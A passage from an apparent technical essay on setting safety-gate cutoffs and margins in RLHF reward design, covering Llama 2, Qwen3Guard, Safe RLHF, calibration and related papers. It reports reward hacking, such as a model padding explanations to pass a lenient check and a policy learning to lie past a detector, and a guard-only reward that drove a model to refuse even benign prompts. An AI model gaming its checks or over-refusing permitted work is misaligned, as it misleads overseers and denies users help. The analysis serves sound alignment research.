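These rates come from prompts that annotators wrote to provoke unsafe behaviour. Most such prompts would presumably carry the tag, so the cutoff has little effect on them. The cutoff mainly affects untagged prompts, where unsafe responses should be much rarer. Suppose 1% of responses to untagged prompts are unsafe and the two rates stay the same. Among 10,000 such responses, the gate would catch 55 unsafe ones and about 530 safe ones, a precision of 9%. The real precision is probably higher, because safe answers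 to ordinary questions ought to score higher than safe answers to provocative ones, but the paper doesn't measure it.

Meta also changed how it trained the safety model, which affects what a cutoff on its score means. The model learned from comparisons, which do not by themselves make a score of 0.5 the boundary between safe and unsafe. Meta added an auxiliary safety loss that trains the model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. With this loss, the model caught 90.4% of unsafe responses at a threshold of 0.5, up from 73.0%.

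The model's accuracy at picking the preferred response rose much less, from 63.7% to 64.5% overall and from 93.0% to 94.3% on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. The extra term may therefore have moved scores to the correct side of 0.5 more than it improved the model's ranking. The paper doesn't report precision at 0.5, so we can't tell how many more safe responses also fell below that threshold.

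The final safety model has the same overall accuracy, 64.5%, as the version with the auxiliary loss, so it is very likely the same design. If so, the two recall figures together imply that, of 100 unsafe responses, 55 score below 0.15, about 35 score between 0.15 and 0.5, and about 10 score above 0.5. The cutoff is well below the nominal boundary, with a safety margin of −0.35 in probability or −1.73 in logits, and it stops only the responses that the safety model scores as clear violations.

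### Reasons for and against a cutoff that low

Touvron and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.15 beyond its precision and recall, and they report no training run with a different cutoff. It is therefore unclear whether a stricter gate would have produced a better model, but their paper contains evidence on both sides.

Unsafe answers to ordinary prompts are rare, so most of what a strict gate stopped there would be harmless, which favours a lax cutoff. Harmless answers can also score close to the boundary. In one test the user asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her for a slice after work. Four cheerful acceptances scored 0.58, 0.63, 0.62 and 0.74 for safety. A cutoff at 0.5 would have passed all four, and a cutoff at 0.65 would have blocked three.

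Blocking an answer of this kind also loses a lot of reward. The acceptance that scored 0.63 for safety scored 0.92 for helpfulness, so blocking it would replace a reward of 2.44 with one of 0.53. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) found a similar loss with a different method, which subtracts a penalty for unsafe responses. A heavy fixed penalty enforced safety strongly but also pushed many borderline-safe, useful responses into the low-reward region, while a lighter, varying penalty left many answers to jailbreak prompts unsafe. This comparison concerns the size of the penalty, so it applies to the cutoff only by analogy.

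The helpfulness model's scores also partly reflect safety, because Meta mixed some safety comparisons into its training data. On the safety test pairs where annotators found one response significantly better, the helpfulness model scored that response higher 89.9% of the time, against 94.3% for the safety model. Some of the 45 unsafe responses that pass the gate would therefore receive low rewards.

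Others would earn a great deal. Touvron and colleagues plot the two scores against each other and find unsafe responses with low safety scores and high helpfulness scores. Their example is an answer to a question about how Ponzi schemes work and how the masterminds set them up. It describes the steps and ends with a warning that such schemes are illegal, and it scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. On a tagged prompt it would earn −1.32. On an untagged one it would pass and earn 3.89, more than any other response mentioned here. (Many readers would find the answer acceptable, since an encyclopaedia might contain it. The Llama 2 paper treats it as unsafe, so part of the dispute is about the true line.)

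A recall of 0.55 is also close to the 57% catch rate at which Cundy and Gleave's policy learned to lie in 93% of its answers. Two differences favour Meta. Every prompt in the lie-detector experiment had a lie available that would earn more than the truth if the detector missed it, whereas most untagged prompts have no unsafe answer that would earn more than a safe one. Meta also collected new comparisons from its latest models every week to keep the reward models accurate on the policy's current responses. Still, if the policy had found the unsafe responses that scored between 0.15 and 0.5, only the helpfulness score would have discouraged it from giving them.

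Meta may have had room to tighten the gate. Even the version trained on all the safety data wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in the helpfulness test set, though the rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Both rates reflect the whole training procedure, of which the gate was a small part. Meta introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm that used the gate only late in development. Earlier versions learned from rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on the best-scoring of several answers. Supervised examples and other safety training also contributed, so Llama 2-Chat's behaviour is weak evidence for or against 0.15.

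### Qwen3Guard's two rewards

Two years later, Alibaba's Qwen Team used its own safety classifier as a gate and published results for two different rewards. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes experiments on Qwen3-4B, a small model that can write out its thinking before it answers. The first reward, called guard-only, is a flat gate:

r = 1 if Qwen3Guard labels both the thinking and the answer "safe"

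r = 0 otherwise

"Controversial" counts as not safe here, so this is the strict reading of the labels. The second reward, called hybrid, uses a helpfulness score W from another reward model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

r = min(−10, W) if Qwen3Guard finds the thinking or the answer unsafe

r = min(−5, W) if the answer is a refusal

r = W otherwise

Because min takes the smaller of two numbers, an unsafe answer can never earn more than −10, however helpful it is, and a refusal can never earn more than −5. A safe and helpful answer always earns more than a refusal as long as the helpfulness scores of ordinary answers stay above −5, and a refusal that scores above −10 always earns more than an unsafe answer. Llama 2's switch doesn't guarantee this order. The order could also fail with min if W fell below −10 for a safe answer, and the report doesn't give the range of W.

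The training prompts were all plain or adversarial harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. Qwen Team first sampled eight answers to each prompt and dropped the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because the policy would learn nothing from them. It tested on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. The judges were WildGuard, a safety classifier from another group, and a much larger Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Neither was Qwen3Guard, so a policy that had only learned to pass the gate would not look safe. The table gives percentages for the mode without written thinking.

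| Training reward | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals | Wins on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Guard-only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Hybrid | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

Arena-Hard tests general answer quality, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The guard-only policy became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so many of those refusals were appropriate. But if the refusal rate covers the whole test set, refusing every harmful prompt would produce a rate of only 90.5%, so the policy must also have refused at least about 135 of the 210 benign prompts.

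A result this extreme does not follow from the previous section's formula. A flat gate should, in the limit, leave the passing outputs in their original proportions. The original model refused 12.9% of the time and was safe 64.7% of the time by WildGuard's count, so refusals made up roughly a fifth of its safe answers, though the proportion varies from prompt to prompt. After training, nearly all of its safe answers were refusals. This looks like the concentration that Dymetman describes, where a policy gives up variety for a higher pass rate. Refusing is easy to generalise because a refusal passes on almost any prompt.

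Training on a safety classifier's reward alone does not always end this way. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) trained several models on feedback from a guard model only. The larger models became less harmful, and they became more helpful on benign and jailbreak prompts and less helpful on harmful ones. Only the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, collapsed, losing 34% of its helpfulness score. The training prompts may explain part of the difference from Qwen Team's result, because a model trained only on harmful requests never loses reward by refusing.

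The hybrid reward lowered refusals to 5.3%, below the original model's rate, and kept safety at 98.1% as measured by WildGuard. But the second judge rated only 86.5% of the hybrid policy's answers safe, compared with 99.7% for guard-only. With written thinking, the figures were similar (97.4% and 83.4% safe, with 6.2% refusals), and the score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

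The hybrid's low refusal rate probably comes from its refusal penalty rather than a laxer cutoff, though several things changed at once. The main reward went from a flat 1 to a helpfulness score, and refusals went from earning 1 to earning at most −5. The treatment of "controversial" outputs probably changed as well. The hybrid formula penalises only "unsafe" outputs, which would let controversial ones earn their full helpfulness score, but the sentence below the formula refers to a test for "safe" instead. This change could explain why the second judge found more unsafe answers, because a policy that loses reward for both refusals and clear violations has an incentive to produce outputs that fall between the two. A run with the strict labels and the refusal penalty together would separate the two effects, but Qwen Team didn't report one.

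### Rewards that grade instead of switching

Llama 2's switch uses the safety score as the reward on one side and the helpfulness score on the other, so the reward never combines the two for the same response. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a combined reward. For each property, the method estimates the probability that the response beats a reference response, then adds the logarithms of these probabilities. If the judgements are independent given the prompt and response, the sum is the log of the probability that the response is good on every property.

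Their example compares a response that has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each of two properties with one that has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Adding the logits gives both responses 4.39, so training would not favour either. Adding the log-probabilities favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 when β = 1. Suppose the first property is safety and the second is helpfulness, and Llama 2's switch uses the same numbers on an untagged prompt. Both safety scores are above 0.15, so only helpfulness counts, and before whitening the switch favours the unbalanced response by a factor of 11.

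The logarithm also flattens the top of the scale. With raw logits and β = 1, a response with a 0.999 chance of beating the reference is upweighted by a factor of 10 relative to one with a 0.99 chance, although people would hardly notice the difference and the reward model probably can't measure it. With log-probabilities the factor is 1.01. Llama 2's formula converts its scores back to logits, so on the helpfulness side of the switch it strongly rewards small improvements among answers that are already very good.

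Wang and colleagues tested their reward on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It beat the plain sum of scores at every strength of KL penalty, but they did not compare it with a switch. The designer must still choose a reference. They used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" for harmlessness and, for helpfulness, a level that only the best 15% of the starting model's answers would reach. The reward rises almost in a straight line below the reference and levels off above it, so the reference works much like a cutoff but without the jump.

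OpenAI's safe-completion training for GPT-5 grades how serious a violation is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* defines the reward as r = h × s. The safety score s is 1 for a response that complies fully with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline or minor one. The helpfulness score h can be high if the response does what the user asked, or if it declines with a clear explanation and useful alternatives. Applied to the comedy-roast scores, this product gives the highest reward to the response that declined and then offered mild jokes, whereas Llama 2's rule would choose the insults or a refusal, depending on the tag. (Since log(h × s) = log h + log s, the product ranks responses as Wang and colleagues' sum would if both scores were probabilities.) The reward has no cutoff where a small change in score flips it, but greater helpfulness can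 again make up for some loss of safety. A fully helpful answer with s = 0.7 earns as much as a fully safe one with h = 0.7. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87%, and found them more helpful in 53% of pairs, against 30% for the refusal-trained model. They also rated a third fewer responses clearly unsafe. On malicious prompts about illegal activity, however, an automatic grader found slightly more unsafe responses than before, though OpenAI's researchers think these were probably less severe. The baseline rewarded correct refusals, so the comparison doesn't show how h × s would do against a gate with a well-placed cutoff.

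## How far above the nominal boundary should the cutoff sit?

Meta placed the Llama 2 cutoff well below the nominal boundary, but the usual reasons for a safety margin favor a cutoff above it. A false pass may do more harm than a false block, the policy may learn to raise its scores without improving its outputs, and the scores may be noisy. Each reason justifies a margin of a different size, so a designer needs to know which one the margin is for.

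### Unequal costs

Let p be the probability that an output with a given score is acceptable, c_pass the cost of a false pass and c_block the cost of a false block. Passing the output has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_pass, and blocking it has an expected cost of p × c_block. Passing is at least as cheap as blocking when

p ≥ c_pass / (c_pass + c_block)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for any decision between two classes. If a false pass is as bad as a false block, the cutoff is 0.5. If it is nine times as bad, the cutoff is 0.9. In logits, the margin is the natural logarithm of that ratio, here 2.2. A gate with this margin blocks some outputs that are probably acceptable. Elkan gives the example of a bank, which may sensibly refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

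If a false pass counts nine times as much as a false block, the weighted errors on the 200 labelled outputs from earlier total 364 at a cutoff of 0.2, 164 at 0.5 and 86 at 0.8. If the two errors count equally, the totals are 44, 36 and 54, so 0.5 is best. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 30 false blocks and removes 12 false passes, which lowers the total when a false pass counts more than 2.5 times as much as a false block. When it counts more than 17.5 times as much, the gate should block even the highest band of scores, which contains 70 acceptable outputs and 4 unacceptable ones. The policy then learns nothing because every output is blocked, so the designer needs a more accurate gating model.

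Each of the two costs is a difference between outcomes. For example, c_pass is how much worse it is to pass an unacceptable output than to block it. Both costs can vary by case. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and refusing it is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and refusing it costs $20 in annoyance. The bank should approve a $10 payment if it is at least 60% likely to be legitimate, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% likely. A reward gate could use a stricter cutoff on prompts where a false pass would do more harm.

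The rule needs p to be a true probability for the outputs that the gate actually receives. Elkan gives a correction for cases where the share of acceptable outputs changes from b to b′ but the scores within each class keep the same distribution. It multiplies the odds p / (1 − p) by

[b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

If a gating model was trained on equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable outputs, but only 20% of the policy's outputs are acceptable, correcting for this difference divides the odds by 4. An output then needs a score of 0.97 to have a 90% chance of being acceptable.

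The same correction makes Llama 2's cutoff of 0.15 look much stricter. About 56% of the responses in Meta's safety data were safe. If the safety score were a true probability on that data, and 99% of responses to untagged prompts were safe, a response to an untagged prompt that scored 0.15 would have a 93% chance of being safe. The cutoff would then suit a designer who considered a false pass about 14 times as bad as a false block. The 99% is a guess and the score may not be a true probability, but the example shows that a cutoff below the nominal boundary is not always lenient.

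### When the policy adapts to the gate

Elkan's rule assumes that moving the cutoff does not change the outputs. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, study people who respond to a cutoff, such as borrowers who open extra credit lines to improve their credit scores. In their model, an institution publishes its rule, and each person can change the features the rule uses, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1, so people make the change if it costs no more than 1. The change does not affect whether they would repay a loan. A person's score is the probability of repayment that their features imply, and a higher score costs more to reach.

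Their Theorem 3.1 shows that as the cutoff rises, accuracy measured after people have adapted climbs to a maximum and then falls. The maximum lies at or above 0.5, the best cutoff when nobody adapts. A cutoff below 0.5 cannot do better, because the extra people it admits are all more likely to default than to repay. The *social burden*, which is the average cost of getting accepted for people who deserve it, never falls as the cutoff rises.

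Suppose anyone can raise their score by up to 0.2, and each increase of 0.1 takes 0.5 units of effort. A cutoff of 0.5 admits everyone who starts at 0.3 or above. A cutoff of 0.7 restores the intended line, since only people who start at 0.5 or above can reach it. But honest people with original scores between 0.5 and 0.7, who would have passed the old cutoff without any effort, now have to raise their scores to pass. Someone at 0.6, for example, has to spend 0.5 units of effort. The table shows the results if people's original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

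| Cutoff | Lowest original score admitted | Accuracy | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 71% | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 74% | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 71% | 1.22 |

Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 adds three points of accuracy, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 adds only one, at a higher burden. Milli and colleagues argue that an institution should usually choose a cutoff between the two ends of such a range, here 0.5 and 0.7. Above 0.7, accuracy falls and the burden keeps rising.

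This margin is added to the one that accounts for a false pass being worse than a false block. If a false pass is nine times as bad, the intended line is 0.9, and restoring it would require a cutoff of 1.1, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

A trained policy resembles these people in some ways. It responds to the gate's rule, and it gains nothing from scoring far above the cutoff, like the applicants Milli and colleagues describe, who move just far enough to be accepted. The KL penalty discourages the policy from changing, as the difficulty of changing does for people.

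The resemblance fails because the theorem requires higher scores to be harder to reach. A KL penalty depends on how rarely the reference model produces an output, and an unacceptable output that scores 0.95 may be more common than one that scores 0.7, and so incur a smaller penalty. Since no fixed distance like 0.2 limits how far the policy can raise its scores, the theorem gives a reason to expect a margin of zero or more but doesn't determine its size. Blocked outputs also can't raise their own scores to pass the gate. An acceptable output that the gate blocks earns a low reward and becomes rarer, which hurts the users who wanted it.

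Milli and colleagues also assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly, but a policy has to discover what passes by sampling. They acknowledge that real people also learn gradually. For example, self-published romance authors swapped tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

### Noise in the score

Engineers face a similar problem when they test products with imperfect instruments. The International Organization of Legal Metrology's guide *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) separates the limit that an item's true value must meet from the limit that its measured value must meet. The distance between the two is a *guard band*. Without one, an item measured exactly at the limit is accepted even though its true value has about a 50% chance of failing the specification.

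The width of the band depends on the *standard uncertainty* u, which is roughly the standard deviation of the measurement error. A common choice is 2u. If the errors are normally distributed, an accepted item then has at most a 2.3% chance of being outside the limit. A band of 1.28u keeps that chance to 10%, and 2.33u keeps it to 1%. Elkan's rule can set the width. If wrongly accepting an item is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the rule requires a 90% chance of conformity, which means a band of 1.28u.

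A language model acting as judge may score the same response differently each time. Suppose its logits have a standard deviation, u, of 0.5. A band of 2u above the nominal boundary puts the cutoff at a logit of 1, or a probability of 0.73. Averaging four independent runs halves u and lowers the cutoff to a probability of 0.62. Reducing the uncertainty lowers both false acceptances and false rejections, which raising the cutoff cannot do. In one of OIML's examples, cutting the uncertainty to a fifth lowered false acceptances from 0.1% to 0.04% and false rejections from 1.5% to 0.07%, without a guard band.

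Guard bands have limits as a model for reward gates. The guide assumes that testers have already corrected for systematic errors, and averaging does not correct a judge that consistently overrates polite insults. A guard band is also unnecessary if the score is an accurate probability that the output is acceptable, because that probability already accounts for the noise, and adding a guard band to Elkan's margin would count the same uncertainty twice.

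Guard bands can also be negative. In another OIML example, police enforce a 100 km/h limit using a radar with a 2% uncertainty. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only at 107 km/h or above. Llama 2's negative margin works the same way.

### Margins on an average

Some training methods put the margin on the policy's average score instead of gating each output. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a cost model on comparisons and on "safe" and "unsafe" labels. The labels fix the nominal boundary at 0, with harmful responses above it and safe ones below. The negated cost is a safety score in logits.

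Dai and colleagues wanted every response to score at least 0. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they instead required the average score to be at least an offset d, which they set to 0 in the first of three training rounds and to 3 in the other two. A single response that scores 3 has a 95% probability of being safe, but an average of 3 is a much weaker guarantee. If 90% of responses score 4 and 10% score −6, the average is 3, even though the 10% are clearly unsafe and a gate at 0 would block them.

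During training, each response in effect earns its helpfulness score plus λ times its safety score. The weight λ rises while the average safety score is below d and falls once it is above. A response can therefore make up for being unsafe by being very helpful, which a gate is supposed to prevent. Over the three rounds, the share of evaluation responses that humans labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The training prompts, the cost model and other settings changed along with d, so the result does not show how much the offset contributed.

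An average measured on a sample may also differ from the true average. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin for this. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the policy to be as helpful as possible under the constraint

mean cost + K(δ) × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

where cost is the negative of the safety score, τ is the chosen limit (0 or below) and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The multiplier is

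K(δ) = 4 × t_B / √B + 2 × t_n / √n

B is the number of responses in a training batch, and n is the number of prompts held back for a final test. The values t_B and t_n come from Student's t distribution and are both about 1.3 when δ = 0.1. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment to compensate for repeated checks during training, which make a policy look safer than it is.

After training, the policy answers the held-back prompts. The method returns the policy if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit τ. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", and the designer may go back to the original model. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ.

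Suppose a batch has 64 responses, the test has 4,000 prompts and costs have a standard deviation of 5. K is then about 0.69, so the mean cost during training has to stay about 3.4 below τ. Training uses this large gap so that the policy is likely to pass the final test, which requires a gap of only about 0.1.

This margin covers uncertainty about the mean, so it shrinks as the sample size grows. It doesn't directly limit the number of unsafe responses. The earlier mixture, in which a tenth of responses are clearly unsafe, has a mean cost of −3 and a standard deviation of 3. With K = 0.69, the left side of the constraint is −0.9, so the mixture satisfies a limit of 0.

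Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. Their own cost model classified 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe on all three. Where both methods gave safe responses, their reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher in 70.21% of cases for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92.2% for Qwen2.5-3B. When GPT-4 compared the two LLaMA3.2-3B policies on 100 prompts, HC-RLHF won 55 to 30 on helpfulness and 46 to 29 on harmlessness. The gain in helpfulness is surprising, because a stricter constraint should leave less room to improve helpfulness.

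In 30 runs with Qwen2-1.5B, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe policy. With so few runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, just under the 10% that δ guarantees. LLaMA3.2-3B was then trained once at each of five limits on average cost. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12.

Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the label terms that Dai and colleagues had used. Zero on such a model's scale is arbitrary, so it need not be the boundary between safe and unsafe. The guarantee also covers only the cost model's own scores, and only if prompts after deployment resemble those used in training.

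### Is it better to err on the strict side?

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested lenient and strict checks in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. In their task, a fixed program allows or blocks an AI agent's actions according to ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. A language model with 4 billion parameters must explain each decision by citing the features that mattered. Because the program is fully known, the researchers could train the model on a flawed check and still score the true faithfulness of every explanation.

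The model began with a faithfulness of 0.731, and training on the exact score raised it to an average of 0.871. Another run trained on a lenient check that tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing nearly every feature is always enough, so the model learned to pad its lists, in one case citing eight features where three determined the decision. Its score on the lenient check ended at 0.940, while its true faithfulness fell to 0.667.

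Errors that made a check too strict also did harm. Random errors in reading which features the model had cited made a check underrate explanations on average. With a 15% error rate per feature, faithfulness ended at 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another, and with a 30% rate it ended at 0.641. These results are about as bad as the lenient check's.

The case for strictness comes from adjusting for how often each check preferred the worse of two explanations. After this adjustment, checks that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as checks that underrated them. In a replication with different software, the ratio was 3.2, but with an uncertainty interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The lenient check did less damage in the replication, lowering faithfulness by 0.017 to 0.096 relative to exact training, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. Arunkumar and colleagues advise designers to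 "bias pessimistic when forced to choose".

This evidence about cutoffs is indirect because the experiments varied what each check measured and never moved a cutoff on one score. A check based on an outdated copy of the rules scored explanations far too low but did no harm, since it still ranked them almost correctly and training compared explanations within a group. If that check were used as a gate, scoring everything too low would have the same effect as raising the cutoff. The padded explanations earned nearly perfect scores from the lenient check, so a stricter cutoff would not have caught them.

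For random errors, the evidence favours neither a strict nor a lenient gate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a coding experiment that tested every combination of false pass and false block rates from 0.05 to 0.50. Ten pairs of settings had the same two rates swapped. The stricter setting, with fewer false passes and more false blocks, did better in six pairs, worse in three and the same in one. The largest difference in peak reward was 0.026, and most runs scored between 0.85 and 0.91. Nearly all the settings had a single run, and the paper concludes that the results establish no general preference. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite work by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false blocks did more damage than random false passes on school mathematics problems.

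The case for a strict cutoff rests on errors that a policy can learn to exploit. Egashira and colleagues found that the effect of these false passes depended mainly on how often the starting model showed the behaviour that triggers them and how well that behaviour agreed with the true reward. A designer could check both before training. If the behaviour that triggers false passes just above the nominal boundary is rare, or often goes with correct answers, adding a margin helps little.

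Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that also supports a strict cutoff. Under this result, the accuracy a policy can reach is limited by how many good outputs still pass when the checker lets almost no bad ones through. A gating model that passes many good outputs at a very strict cutoff is therefore more valuable than one with a better average error rate.

Designers can also deal with a lenient gate by trusting its rejections more than its passes. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies checkers whose rejections are nearly always right but whose passes are often wrong. Language models checking their own answers to olympiad problems rejected few correct answers but flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. The paper recommends using rejections as trusted counterexamples and treating passes as unlabelled. This avoids rewarding false passes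 without a stricter cutoff, but the policy also gets no direct reward for good outputs.

### What a margin costs in good outputs

In the 200-output example, tightening from 0.5 to 0.8 more than doubled the false blocks. Even a narrow guard band can reject many good items. In OIML's example of a resistor factory, a band of half the standard uncertainty leads inspectors to reject 16 of every 100 resistors, including 7 good ones. In its ball bearing example, 4.2% of the output is defective. To reduce the defective bearings that are accepted to 0.1% of output, the manufacturer has to throw away good bearings equal to 7.5% of output, so nearly two thirds of the rejects are good.

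A stricter cutoff can leave the policy with less to learn from. If GRPO samples eight responses to a prompt and all of them fail a flat gate, they get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If a stricter cutoff reduces the share of passing responses to a hard prompt from 20% to 5%, the chance that all eight fail rises from 17% to 66%. If refusals still pass, the policy may learn to refuse, as Qwen Team's did under a strict guard reward.

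The losses also fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the lending threshold therefore widened the gap between the burdens that creditworthy people in the two groups would face to qualify. Raising a reward gate's cutoff would similarly widen the disadvantage for acceptable outputs on subjects, or in dialects, that the gating model tends to underrate. Difficulty can have a similar effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter. Adding a margin to a gating model like that would remove the most reward from the problems where the policy has the most to learn.

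## How reliable are a gating model's scores near the cutoff?

Elkan's cost rule treats the gating model's score as the probability that an output is acceptable. That reading is safe only if the model is *calibrated*. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, write the condition as

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X)

For a gate, f(X) is the score of an output X, and Y is 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if not. Among outputs with a score of 0.8, 80% should be acceptable.

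The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, sort labelled outputs into bands by score, find the gap in each band between the average score and the share of acceptable outputs, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acceptable share in band b − mean score in band b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in band b and N is the total, so a band with few outputs counts for little.

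### A low average error with a bad band at the cutoff

Suppose a designer thinks a false pass is four times as bad as a false block. Elkan's rule then puts the cutoff at 0.8. The designer checks the gating model on 1,000 labelled outputs, with these invented results:

| Score | Outputs | Mean score | Acceptable share | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
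| 0.2 to 0.5 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 40 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 500 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Only 24 of the 40 outputs just above the cutoff are acceptable, even though the expected calibration error (ECE) is low, at 0.021. These 40 outputs make up 7% of those that pass but account for 16 of the 31 false passes. Each false pass counts as 4 units of loss and each false block as 1, so passing all 40 gives a loss of 64 and blocking them gives 24. The gate should therefore block them.

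A low ECE limits the damage on this set. Rossellini and colleagues prove that acting on the scores instead of the true probabilities adds at most the ECE to the average loss, if the penalties for the two errors are scaled to sum to 1. With penalties of 0.8 and 0.2, the extra loss here is 0.008 per output, which is small because only 4% of outputs fall in the bad band. If training moved 40% of the policy's outputs into that band and the acceptable share there stayed at 60%, the extra loss would be 0.08.

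Wide bands can also hide errors almost completely. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, three quarters of the outputs are acceptable and score 0.749, and the rest are unacceptable and score 0.751. A cutoff of 0.75 passes every unacceptable output and blocks every acceptable one. A band that contains both scores has a mean score of 0.7495 and an acceptable share of 0.75, so the measured ECE is almost zero. Without banding, the ECE is 0.376.

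The example is contrived, but it shows why the choice of bands matters. Rossellini and colleagues argue that no method can reliably estimate the unbanded ECE of a model with continuous scores from finite data, and they propose the *Cutoff Calibration Error* instead. Each interval of scores has a value, which is the sum of Y − f(X) over the outputs in that interval divided by the number of outputs in the whole set. The error is the largest absolute value over all intervals. It can be estimated from data, and it is 0.19 in the contrived example. But it also gives little weight to rare scores. In the table, the band above the cutoff has a gap of 0.25 but contributes only 0.010, because it holds 4% of the outputs.

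Labelling outputs drawn directly from the band around the cutoff is therefore worthwhile. If 85% of the outputs in the band are acceptable, 100 labels are enough to estimate that share to within about 7 percentage points. If the band holds 4% of the policy's outputs, getting 100 labels from it by sampling all outputs at random would take about 2,500 labels.

Many papers on guard models (classifiers that screen prompts or responses for safety) compute ECE in a way that suits a gate even less. They group verdicts by *confidence*, the probability of whichever label the model chose, so safety scores of 0.9 and 0.1 fall in the same band. Suppose 100 outputs score 0.9 and 80 are acceptable, while another 100 score 0.1 and none are. Then 180 of the 200 verdicts are right, which matches the 90% confidence, so the ECE is zero. But among the outputs scoring 0.9, the gate passes 20 bad ones, twice as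 many as the score implies.

### Measurements on guard models

Guard models have mostly done badly by this confidence-based measure. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. They plotted the confidence of four models on one benchmark, and three of the four gave most verdicts more than 90% confidence.

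Newer models rank examples better without having much better probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models. Qwen3Guard, at 8 billion parameters, ranked unsafe examples best across all possible thresholds, with an average precision-recall score of 94.06 against 92.66 for the paper's own LLaDA-Guard. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, LLaDA-Guard did better, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with "unsafe" as the positive class) of 84.91 against Qwen3Guard's 82.75. LLaDA-Guard also had a lower expected calibration error (ECE), at 8.75% against 13.84%. A designer who picks a gating model by its ranking ability would have to find a new cutoff for it, because 0.5 may be wrong.

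Some gating models give almost no scores between zero and one, so moving the cutoff barely changes their verdicts. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. Raising its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 as a safety margin would change at most 0.2% of verdicts. When limited to wrongly flagging 1% of safe content, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. Lek and colleagues saw a related pattern in ordinary guard models. As they revealed a prompt from left to right, the score often jumped from low to nearly certain when one unsafe-looking phrase appeared.

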